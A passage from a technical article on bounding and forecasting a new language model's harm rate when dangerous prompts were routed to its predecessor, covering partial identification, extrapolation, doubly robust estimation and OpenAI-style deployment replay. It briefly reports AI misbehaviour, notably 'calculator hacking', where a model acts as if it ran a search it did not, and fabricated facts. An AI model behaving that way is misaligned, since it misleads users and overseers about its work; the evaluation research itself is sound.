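| Release the bare model | 7.65 to 107.65 | 95 | 100% |

The rule favours the fallback. It would favour the bare model only if the developer could rule out a harm rate above 10%. The calculation assumes the classifier catches every dangerous prompt, and it does not count the value of useful answers to legitimate users whom the classifier diverts.

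### Assuming the new version is no worse

Few people would believe a harm rate of 100%, so evaluators may want to narrow the range with an assumption. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds.

The simplest assumption is that the new version is no worse than its predecessor on any prompt type. Economists often make the equivalent assumption that a treatment harms nobody, and it can narrow the bounds even for groups that never received the treatment. In the example, assuming this limits h to 5% and puts D between −11.75 and −6.75, so D is negative and its range is 95% narrower.

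Assuming that h is at most 5% assumes what the comparison was meant to show, because the break-even rate is above 5% and the new version is safer at any h below it. Manski lists choosing assumptions to produce a predetermined conclusion among the practices behind incredible certitude.

The developer could point out that the new version did better on the other two types. (The next section examines whether safety on one type carries over to another.) But models often fail on different prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared seven models on 6,000 prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. Models from the same family share more failures, as 43 prompts drew harmful responses from all three of Google's Gemma models and none of the others. That partly supports the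 assumption for a successor trained in much the same way, but it also suggests that the successor will inherit its predecessor's weaknesses.

A milder assumption is that a version's harm rate rises with the danger of the prompt. Then h is at least 0.3%, the new version's rate on borderline prompts, and D is at least −11.45. This barely changes the lower end and leaves the upper end, which matters for safety, unchanged. The assumption could also be false, because blatant requests may be easier for a model to recognise and refuse than borderline ones.

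### Monotonicity in measured performance

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a diagnostic model is updated after its randomised trial, because repeating the trial for every update would be too slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) uses the original trial to put bounds on how patients would fare with the updated model.

The main assumption is *performance monotonicity*. If two models give the same output for a patient, the patient does no worse with the one that performs better overall, because clinicians trust it more. Among the models in the trial that gave a patient the same output as the updated model, those that performed worse than the update set a lower limit on the patient's expected outcome, and those that performed better set an upper limit. If no model in the trial gave that output, the expected outcome could be anywhere in its possible range.

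If the trial included two models, the data can refute this assumption. The analyst takes the patients for whom both models gave the same output and compares the outcomes of those assigned to each model. If patients did worse with the better-performing model, the assumption is false.

A developer could adapt the idea by assuming that a version with a better score on a safety benchmark has no higher harm rate on any prompt type. If the new version scored better than its predecessor, h would again be at most 5%. The developer can check this assumption against past releases because it covers other pairs of versions, unlike the claim that the new version is no worse. A single earlier pair in which the better-scoring version had a higher harm rate on some prompt type would refute the assumption.

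A rule that passes the check could still be false. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, stress that an assumption may hold for the models in a trial but fail for later ones. They also think the simple form of performance monotonicity is probably invalid outside a narrow range of settings, since clinicians who trust a model more will also follow its mistakes more often.

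Chen and Oberst warn that a model can become more accurate on average while becoming less accurate for an important subgroup. In their simulation, one untested model predicts disease correctly for 62.5% of patients and another for 47.5%, but the simulation's formulas give survival rates of 48% with the first and 71% with the second. The more accurate model raises alerts for patients whom doctors were already watching closely. A language model's benchmark score might also improve because it handles common prompts better, even as it handles rare, dangerous ones worse. General capability is an even less reliable guide. In the study of seven models, the largest Gemma model had a harm rate of 6.19%, while the two smaller ones had rates of 5.1% and 5.3%.

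The medical method also relies on information that the developer in the example lacks, which is the new model's output for each case. Researchers can run an updated diagnostic model on old patient records, so they only have to put bounds on the consequences of its output. Applied strictly to the example, Chen and Oberst's method would leave h anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues got narrower bounds by adding the assumption that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. In five experiments with bail data and simulated outcomes, their ranges all contained the true value and were 0.12 to 0.45 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 to 0.80 for the earlier method. Their method also needs the new model's output for each case, which for a language model means running it on the prompts.

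### Smoothness across similar prompts

Another option is to assume that similar prompts have similar harm rates. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, express this with a *Lipschitz* condition. The average outcome can differ between two cases by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a number the analyst chooses. Each case with data then sets an upper and a lower limit on the average outcome for a case without data, and the tightest limits are the bounds. A small L is a strong assumption, and a very large L brings back the worst-case bounds.

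Suppose the developer places ordinary, borderline and dangerous prompts one step apart on a scale of danger. The new version's harm rate rises by 0.295 percentage points from ordinary to borderline prompts. If it rose by no more than that from borderline to dangerous prompts, h would be at most 0.595%, and D would be at most about −11.2.

The same reasoning would have failed for the predecessor. Its harm rate rises by 0.49 points on the first step, which would limit its rate on dangerous prompts to 0.99%, but the actual rate is 5%. Khan and colleagues warn that the data give only a minimum for L, and that outcomes may vary much more sharply in the region without data.

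They therefore advise against committing to one value of L. Analysts should decide what result they need and then ask whether the smoothness it requires is plausible. In the example, D is negative as long as the new version's harm rate rises by less than 11.45 points from borderline to dangerous prompts, about two and a half times the predecessor's rise of 4.5 points. This restates the break-even rate in a form the developer can compare with earlier models.

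Khan and colleagues tested the method on a record of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose featured articles at random. They discarded data to imitate a site that never showed certain articles to certain users, then estimated the click rate of rules that would show those articles. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits had no overlap. With L set to 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ranges. Predictions from a fitted model alone were too high.

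Distance is much harder to define for text than for Yahoo visitors, who each had only five recorded characteristics. Khan and colleagues note that when cases have very many features, most cases are far apart and the bounds become loose. Changing one word can also turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, so a measure based on wording would put prompts with very different harm rates close together. A measure based on danger avoids that problem, but it puts the dangerous prompts beyond all of the new version's data.

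### Sensitivity analysis for a trimmed comparison

Ma and colleagues use smoothness to bound the bias that trimming could have introduced. They calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the part of the effect with good overlap. For the rest, they find the largest bias that any outcome function satisfying the Lipschitz condition could cause, and widen the interval to allow for it. They then raise the Lipschitz constant L until the conclusion no longer holds, and compare that value with how sharply outcomes vary where overlap is good.

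In the first simulation, cases had a single characteristic, and those at either end of its range almost always received the same treatment. The analyst trimmed the data at whichever cut-off gave the shortest interval. As the region of poor overlap grew, the trimmed interval contained the true effect less often. Adding the end points of the two intervals, each calculated at the 97.5% level, gave a 95% interval for the whole effect that still contained the true effect as often as it should. It was also shorter than an interval that made worst-case allowances everywhere, as long as the region of poor overlap was small.

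The researchers repeated the test with 539 people from a randomised trial of bonuses for unemployed workers who found jobs. The trial gave a reliable estimate of the effect, and they resampled the data to make overlap poor. Trimming overestimated the effect, and its intervals often missed the true value. In every scenario, the interval for the poorly covered part, averaged over 100 runs, contained the true value.

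These results are encouraging, but the exposure probabilities in the job data never fell below 0.5%, so even the worst-covered cases had some chance of receiving either treatment. The method also assumes normally distributed noise, which poorly describes a yes-or-no outcome that occurs a few times in 100,000. The comparison value for L comes from the region with good overlap, and a value from that region would have been misleading for the predecessor.

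In another of their simulations, the analyst could collect data to fill a gap either in the middle of the range or at its two ends. The exposure probabilities in the two places were nearly the same. The trimmed interval contained the true effect in only 5% of runs after the analyst filled the middle, but in 90% after the analyst filled the ends. Data on both sides of the middle already limited the possible values there, whereas the ends had data on only one side. Dangerous prompts are at the end of the danger scale, so new data on them is more useful than new data on borderline ones.

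### Adding sampling error

The bounds so far treat the five known harm rates as exact. With a log of a million prompts, the standard error of each end of the range is about 2.3 per 100,000. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) shows how to account for this sampling error with an interval that has a chosen probability of covering the true value, rather than the whole range.

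For 95% coverage, the analyst extends each end of the range by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, as *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) explains. The smaller multiplier is enough when the ends are far apart, because the true value can then be close to only one of them and sampling error can cause a miss on only one side. The multiplier rises to 1.96 as the ends meet. In the example, the interval runs from −15.6 to +92.1. More data would shrink the margins but not the range between them, which is 100 wide.

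If h were at most 5%, the interval would run from about −15.6 to −3.1, so the new version would still be safer after allowing for sampling error. In a small log, combining assumptions can cause the estimated lower end to come out above the upper end. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposes an interval that still works in this case. It is usually a 90% interval for the range joined with a standard 95% interval for a single value that remains well defined even if the assumptions are wrong.

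Confidence intervals are harder to construct for smoothness bounds. Khan and colleagues explain that estimates of these bounds converge too slowly for the standard methods, and they leave the problem to future work.

The break-even rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is about 7.2% to 16.3% with a million prompts and about 10.3% to 13.2% with ten million. A cautious developer with a log of a million prompts should aim for a harm rate below about 7%.

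A larger log would not fix grading errors. Developers often use AI models to decide which responses are harmful, and several graders may make the same mistake. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if graders' errors can depend on one another in any way, their answers place no limits on the true rate without further assumptions. Small errors matter when harm is rare. If a grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the new version's ordinary responses and none of the predecessor's, these errors would add 9.9 per 100,000 to the new version's total and lower the apparent break-even rate from 11.75% to 1.85%.

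## Predicting the missing harm rate from other prompts

The bounds on D are 100 per 100,000 apart, and a developer may want a single number instead. The developer can get one through *outcome regression*, which here means predicting how the new version would answer dangerous prompts from how it answered the others. The developer fits a model of each version's harm rate, such as a simple regression or a neural network that reads the prompt, and uses it to predict a rate for every prompt type. These predictions replace the logged rates in the formula for D. The prediction stays close to the data for a type that a version has answered many times. If the version has never answered a type, the prediction is an *extrapolation*, which is correct only if the pattern in the other types also holds for that one.

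In the example, the new version's harm rate is 0.5 times the predecessor's on ordinary prompts and 0.6 times on borderline ones. Suppose the developer applies the 0.6 ratio to dangerous prompts, because they resemble borderline prompts more than ordinary ones. The predecessor's harm rate on dangerous prompts is 5%, so the new version's predicted rate is 3%. The new version's predicted total is then 7.65 + 3 = 10.65 harmful responses per 100,000, compared with the predecessor's 19.4, so D is −8.75.

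The prediction accounts for 3 of the 10.65 expected failures. If a dangerous failure counts 100 times as much as any other, it accounts for 300 out of 307.65, so almost all of the new version's expected harm is a guess.

The 0.6 ratio is uncertain because, in a log of a million prompts, it is based on about 5 harmful responses from the new version and 36 from the predecessor. The 95% interval for the predicted rate is about 1.2% to 7.7%, allowing for chance in these counts and in the predecessor's 5%. This interval is valid only if the ratio is the same for borderline and dangerous prompts, which cannot be checked from the log.

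### How the answer depends on the rule

Other rules match the known harm rates just as well and give different answers:

| Rule for the new version's rate on dangerous prompts | Predicted rate | New version's total per 100,000 | D per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ratio to the predecessor as on borderline prompts (0.6) | 3% | 10.65 | −8.75 |
| Ratio keeps rising by 0.1 per type (0.7) | 3.5% | 11.15 | −8.25 |
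| Same gap to the predecessor as on borderline prompts (0.2 points) | 4.8% | 12.45 | −6.95 |
| Straight line through the new version's own two rates | 0.6% | 8.2 | −11.2 |
| Logistic curve through the new version's own two rates | 15.3% | 23.0 | +3.6 |

The last two rules space the three types equally on a scale of danger. The logistic curve, the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes, assumes that the odds of a harmful response rise by the same factor at each step, about sixty here. Under this assumption, the new version looks worse than its predecessor.

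King and Zeng (2006) prove in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that the farther an inference is from the data, the more it depends on the choice of statistical model. They warn that even when a model fits well, conclusions drawn from it can rest largely on speculation hidden in convenient assumptions.

A straight line through the predecessor's first two rates falls far short of its actual 5% on dangerous prompts, as the smoothness bound did, while a logistic curve overshoots at 20.2%. This is a reason to prefer the first three rules, which start from the 5%. But these rules assume that the two versions differ on dangerous prompts much as they do on borderline ones, and the developer wants to find out whether that is true.

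Some methods extrapolate more carefully. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) describes one that fits a flexible model where the groups overlap, then extends its trends with smooth curves. The paper's own method treats poor overlap as a matter of degree instead of drawing a sharp line between the two regions. Both methods keep the original target population, but they still need trends in the data to continue where the groups don't overlap.

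### Why doubly robust estimators don't help

A *doubly robust* estimator combines a prediction with importance weights. For the new version, the formula is:

V = (1/n) × Σ { m(xᵢ) + zᵢ × [yᵢ − m(xᵢ)] / e(xᵢ) }

The sum runs over every prompt in the log, and zᵢ is 1 if prompt i went to the new version and 0 if it didn't. The first term is the predicted harm rate. The second corrects it using the difference between actual and predicted harm on the prompts that the new version answered. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the exposure probabilities are right, which is why it is called "doubly robust".

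Suppose the developer's outcome model is poor and gives the new version the predecessor's rates on ordinary and borderline prompts, and 3% on dangerous ones. The predictions add up to 9.9 + 4.5 + 3 = 17.4 per 100,000. The correction subtracts 4.95 for ordinary prompts and 1.8 for borderline ones, which fixes the errors on both types and brings the total to 10.65. Dangerous prompts get no correction because their zᵢ is always 0, so the estimate keeps the 3% even if the true rate is different.

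When a log is missing actions, the doubly robust estimator fills the gap with the model's prediction. Sachdeva and colleagues show algebraically that the resulting bias is the average prediction error on the missing part, and *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the same account. In the example, the bias is 100 × (predicted rate − true rate) per 100,000. If the true rate is 20%, the estimate is too low by 17 per 100,000. Knowing the exposure probabilities exactly doesn't help, because the usual guarantee assumes overlap.

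In Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, predicting the missing rewards with a good regression model worked better than assuming the worst reward. When they weakened the model by training it on fewer input features, the methods that relied on it performed much worse. They conclude that these methods have no safeguard against unknown bias in the regression model.

The estimate for this type is all prediction when the classifier misses no prompts, but a few missed prompts can make it erratic. Suppose again that the classifier misses ten of the thousand dangerous prompts, each with a weight of 100. The predictions for all thousand prompts add up to 1,000 × 3% = 30, and the corrections subtract 10 × 100 × 3% = 30. These cancel, leaving only the noisy weighted count from the ten responses, so the type contributes 0, 10 or 20 per 100,000, as it did with weighting alone.

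Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, measured how this protection weakens as overlap gets worse. They simulated studies of 500 people with a true effect of 1 and used a wrong outcome model. When overlap was good and 40% of people received the treatment, the doubly robust estimator had a typical error of 0.14, compared with 0.40 for the outcome model alone. When overlap was poor, the doubly robust estimator did worse than the outcome model alone, with an error of 2.11 compared with 1.09. They advise analysts to check overlap first and, if it is poor, to consider trimming or overlap weights. In this setting, both methods would drop the dangerous prompts.

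### Hiding a prompt type as a check

The developer can test its method on a type of prompt for which it knows the new version's harm rate. It hides the new version's responses to borderline prompts, then multiplies the old version's rate of 0.5% by 0.5, the ratio from ordinary prompts. This predicts a rate of 0.25%. The true rate is 0.3%, so the prediction is a sixth too low and underestimates the total by 0.45 per 100,000.

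This *hold-out check* can rule out some bad methods. If the developer had assumed that the gap between the versions was the same as on ordinary prompts, 0.005 percentage points, it would have predicted a harm rate of 0.495%, far above the true rate. The check cannot test the two curves in the table, because it leaves only one point to fit each curve.

Passing the check proves little about dangerous prompts, because the check uses only ordinary and borderline responses and so gives the same result in World A and World B. Passing matters only if there is a separate reason to expect dangerous prompts to follow the same pattern as ordinary and borderline ones.

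The check is also weak at this sample size. In a log of a million prompts, the new version answers 1,800 borderline prompts, so the predicted harm rate of 0.25% corresponds to 4.5 harmful responses and the true rate of 0.3% to 5.4. If the new version were no better than its predecessor on borderline prompts, it would give nine harmful responses on average, with a 12% chance of five or fewer.

More hidden types would help if the unseen type were like the hidden ones. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) gives forecast intervals for the error of predictions carried from one setting, or domain, to another. The intervals have guaranteed coverage when the domains are independent draws from the same distribution. Under that kind of assumption, the error on a new type has an even chance of exceeding the one error the developer has seen. With 19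 hidden types, the chance that the new error exceeds all the previous ones would fall to 5%.

Dangerous prompts are a biased sample, because the classifier picked them out for being dangerous. The developer can only hide types of prompts that it was willing to let the new version answer.

A developer may train a neural network on its log and find that it predicts a random held-out tenth of the responses well, but this is a different kind of hold-out from the one above. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, distinguishes such out-of-sample tests from out-of-domain ones, where the test data come from a different distribution. Andrews and colleagues found that the two can favour opposite methods. In predicting how people value risky gambles, flexible algorithms did better than economic models within a domain and worse across domains.

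The most relevant check would take an earlier pair of versions that had both answered the dangerous type of prompt, hide those results, and predict the change in harm rate from borderline prompts. A developer with such records could repeat this for each past release to see how accurate the predictions would have been.

### Whether changes carry over between types

The published record suggests that they often don't. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 study from OpenAI, list harm rates by category in ChatGPT traffic for four releases of GPT-5-series reasoning models. The figures are harmful responses per 100,000 model replies, as labelled by AI graders:

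| Release | Hate | Violent wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.4 → 38.0 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 19.7 → 24.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 24.9 → 15.9 |

The rates for hate and violent wrongdoing moved in opposite directions at every release. Predicting GPT-5.1's hate rate from the change in violent wrongdoing would have given 6.4 per 100,000, a sixth of the actual rate. Except for the rise in violent wrongdoing from 19.7 to 24.9, these changes are too large to be chance. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three models, so the hate rates represent roughly 23 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 76 from GPT-5.1.

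Similar categories were better predictors. The harassment rate rose, fell and rose again along with the hate rate, but by different amounts. In GPT-5.1, for example, harassment roughly doubled while hate more than tripled. So the most similar category may predict the direction of a change but not its size.

These figures reflect changes in traffic as well as differences between the models. The GPT-5 sample covers August to November 2025, and the GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March 2026. Each figure depends on both how often users made a certain kind of request and how often the model responded harmfully, so an increase in hateful requests would raise it even if the model stayed the same. Williams and colleagues found that, in the median category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than between adjacent ones, although changes to the models' instructions may account for some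 of this.

Comparing models on identical prompts avoids the problem of changing traffic. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages based on real chats. They checked whether the responses broke any of nine requirements meant to stop chatbots from encouraging unhealthy attachment. They also compared each of four models released in September 2026 with the most recent earlier model they had tested from the same company.

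All four newer models imitated human speech less, with violation rates 9.9 to 34.8 percentage points lower. But only two of the four got better at telling users who treat the chatbot as a person that it is an AI. Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate on this requirement was 16.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7's. GPT-6 Astra did not improve on it either, although its overall violation rate was 19.2%, down from 27.2% for GPT-5.5. A developer that used the overall trend to predict the change on this requirement would have been wrong about both models.

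Other comparisons of versions show similar splits:

- *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that, from one generation of GPT models to the next, the success rate of harmful requests fell by 4% for text alone and rose by 18% for prompts that combined text with other media.
- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The GPT and Grok families got worse. In the Qwen family, the larger model improved and the smaller one got worse.

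*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), however, reports that models rely on a shared internal mechanism to produce different types of harm. To test this, the researchers used harmful requests from one category, excluding any that also belonged to a second, to choose which parts of a model to remove, then tested the model on the second category. If a developer's safety training weakened such a mechanism, it could also make the model safer on dangerous prompts that the training never covered. But the training might work in some other way, such as by teaching the model to recognise particular requests, and a shared mechanism wouldn't guarantee the same proportional improvement on all prompts.

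Huang and colleagues also found that models that did well on one requirement usually did well on others. The correlation across models between expressing emotions and presenting themselves as a substitute for human relationships was 0.93. This helps in guessing which of two unrelated models is safer, but successive versions from one company differ less, so exceptions to this pattern matter more. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that even models whose training differed only in the random seed can fail on noticeably different prompts.

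### Adding a range to the prediction

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) point out in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* that a model can be exactly right wherever there are data and still be wrong beyond them. Extrapolating therefore amounts to assuming, with complete certainty, that the model needs no correction in the unseen region. They propose using a range or a probability distribution for the correction instead, based on outside evidence such as other studies or expert judgement.

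In the example, the developer can multiply the ratio of 0.6 by a factor k, which plain extrapolation sets to 1. The new version stops being safer overall when k reaches about 3.9, which corresponds to the break-even harm rate of 11.75%. Whether k could be that large depends on how much the change between versions can differ from one prompt type to another.

In OpenAI's figures, the changes in hate and violent wrongdoing differed by factors of about 6.0, 2.7 and 3.4 at the three releases. If k is between 1/6 and 6, the new version's harm rate on dangerous prompts would be between 0.5% and 18%, and D would be between −11.25 and +6.25 per 100,000. This range for D is less than a fifth as wide as the bounds without assumptions but still includes zero.

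The factor-of-six limits on k may be too wide for a typical pair of categories, because hate and violent wrongdoing differ more than most pairs and shifts in traffic probably exaggerated the differences. The limits could also be too narrow for dangerous prompts, since ChatGPT's everyday traffic is weak evidence about requests that a developer considers too risky for its new model to answer.

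## Running both versions on the same recorded prompts

A developer can use *replay*, which means running a model on recorded prompts or conversations to see how it would have answered. In a log of a million prompts, the predecessor answered a thousand dangerous ones, and the developer can send those thousand to the new version. During the release, the classifier decided which version received a dangerous prompt, but in a replay the developer can have both versions answer every prompt. Overlap then holds by design, so the comparison needs no weights, trimming or extrapolation.

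The responses go to graders, so a harmful answer never reaches the person who asked for it. The developer has to switch off the classifier for the replay, or the fallback will send the dangerous prompts to the predecessor again and the replay will measure the deployed system instead of the model alone.

If the new version responds harmfully to 80 of the thousand prompts, its harm rate on dangerous prompts is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 6.3% to 9.7%, and D is −11.75 + 8 = −3.75 per 100,000. The new version is then worse than its predecessor on dangerous prompts but still safer overall. Removing the classifier would add three harmful responses per 100,000 prompts, since the total is 12.65 with the classifier and its fallback and 15.65 without them. If a dangerous failure counts 100 times as much as any other, the new version's expected harm is 807.65, compared with 514.4 for its predecessor.

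Sampling error still leaves a 95% interval for D of about −8.6 to +1.1. Most of that width now comes from ordinary and borderline prompts, where harmful responses are scarce. The developer can replay those prompts too. If both versions answered all million prompts and the harm rates stayed the same, the interval would shrink to about −7.4 to −0.1.

The developer has to run the prompts on each version whose log doesn't contain them. In offensive cybersecurity, the flagged prompts are in Opus 4.8's log, so Anthropic would have to run both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on them. If an attack appeared after the predecessor was retired, the prompts are in the new version's log, so the developer has to run the predecessor on them.

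Some of the flagged prompts will be false alarms, and the developer should filter these out by reading only the prompts. If graders also see the responses, they may judge a prompt more dangerous because it got a harmful answer.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale. Williams and colleagues, whose harm rates by category showed how poorly changes carry over from one type to another, collected those rates to check a method they call deployment simulation. It forecasts how often a model will misbehave before the developer releases it:

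1. They sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. For each one they keep the conversation up to that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. They fix a grader for each category, which is a set of instructions to GPT-5 Thinking. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
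5. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of its 20 categories are disallowed content, such as extremism, and nine are misaligned conduct, such as making up facts. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 and reconstructed forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

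They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic and every conversation with a file attachment. A developer replaying dangerous prompts shouldn't make the same exclusions, since a request may be dangerous only because of an attached file.

Uniform sampling is also inefficient for rare types. A sample of 200,000 prompts from the example's traffic would contain about 200 dangerous ones, whereas the log of flagged prompts contains them all. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a general audience, gives the method's limit as behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

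### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the disallowed-content categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). Predictions based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test set of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were correct for seven (54%).

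Three of the test set's six misses were for extremism. No model had failed on any of its extremism prompts, so the test set could not show a change, which Williams and colleagues count as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the gap is smaller, with the simulation scoring nine out of ten and the test set seven, but the test set is still not much use for detecting changes in extremism.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, and any method that roughly identified the common ones would get a high correlation.

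A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that rates stay the same between versions. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues note that the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. But they chose those 11 categories using the outcome. By definition, the old rate is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them, and before a release nobody knows which categories they will be.

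In the example, the old rate corresponds to the predecessor's 5% on dangerous prompts. The evidence from GPT-5.4 doesn't show that a replay would estimate the new version's true rate more accurately than assuming it is still 5%, but a replay is more likely to reveal a large change.

### What OpenAI fixed in advance

OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", meaning that the team filed them publicly before seeing the results. According to Williams and colleagues, the team filed forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the new forecasts were blind to the outcome even though they came after the release.

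After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. An error in their code had made the estimates from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a poor forecast.

| Forecasts | Categories where the simulation beat the old rate | p-value | Categories where it beat Challenging Prompts | p-value |
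|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Filed 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better. The simulation failed to beat the old rate at every stage. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts looked strongest before the coding error was fixed. The corrected p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmation.

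They also predicted that any new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 would appear in at most about 0.003% of responses, and their audit of production traffic found none above that rate. This assumes the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations.

### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been much closer. The simulation had done better with GPT-5.1, which introduced the behaviour, because the automated audit would have caught it before release.

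A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real product or because users' prompts have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by first replaying GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. This kept the model and prompts the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the environment. To isolate the effect of changed prompts, they then compared this replay with one of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, which differed only in the prompts.

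The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that this error came from their sampling software, which differed from the product's and which they have since changed.

Errors of this size matter in the example. If the replay gives 8% and the true rate is 1.5 times that, the new version responds harmfully to 12% of dangerous prompts, just above the break-even rate of 11.75%. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by at least a factor of 1.5. Changes in users' prompts contributed to some of those errors. Such changes would matter less for a rate within a single prompt type, but the environment would still distort that rate.

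The developer can check whether the replay environment misses harmful responses by replaying the predecessor on the same prompts, instead of relying on its recorded answers. Suppose the predecessor responds harmfully to 4% of dangerous prompts in the replay, although its rate in real use was 5%. The replay seems to miss a fifth of the harmful responses. If it misses the same fraction for the new version, a replay rate of 8% corrects to 10%. The fraction could differ, particularly when the new version uses tools that the predecessor rarely used.

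### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations gave forecasts that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time.

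Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined five OpenAI models in more detail. They ranked the models within each category by WildChat replay and by real traffic, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. Replaying WildChat prompts even elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real traffic. But the errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, which work through many steps with tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

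WildChat is probably a poor source of dangerous prompts, because people who agree to publish their conversations may keep sensitive requests out of them. Even at the example's rate, 100,000 conversations would include only about a hundred dangerous prompts. If eight of those hundred got harmful answers, the harm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 15%. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's usual safeguards on, so their results describe deployed systems, not models without safeguards.

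Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This could mean that everyday conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. They also offer a more cautious explanation, that common failures such as overconfidence drive both scores. In that case, the agreement would not be evidence about rare dangerous prompts.

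### When the harm depends on who is asking

So far, graders have judged each response by its text, but sometimes the text isn't enough. The harm from exploit code, for example, depends on who receives it, so the developer would want to know what happened after the response, from users' reports or evidence of misuse. Replay can't provide this information because replayed responses are never sent to users.

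Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to fill in the missing outcomes. They combine three sources of data: a large log in which users chose their own model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a replay. Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when the response to prompt x was m. Their theorem gives the expected outcome of using model a on prompt x:

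q(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over the responses M that model a gives to x in the replay

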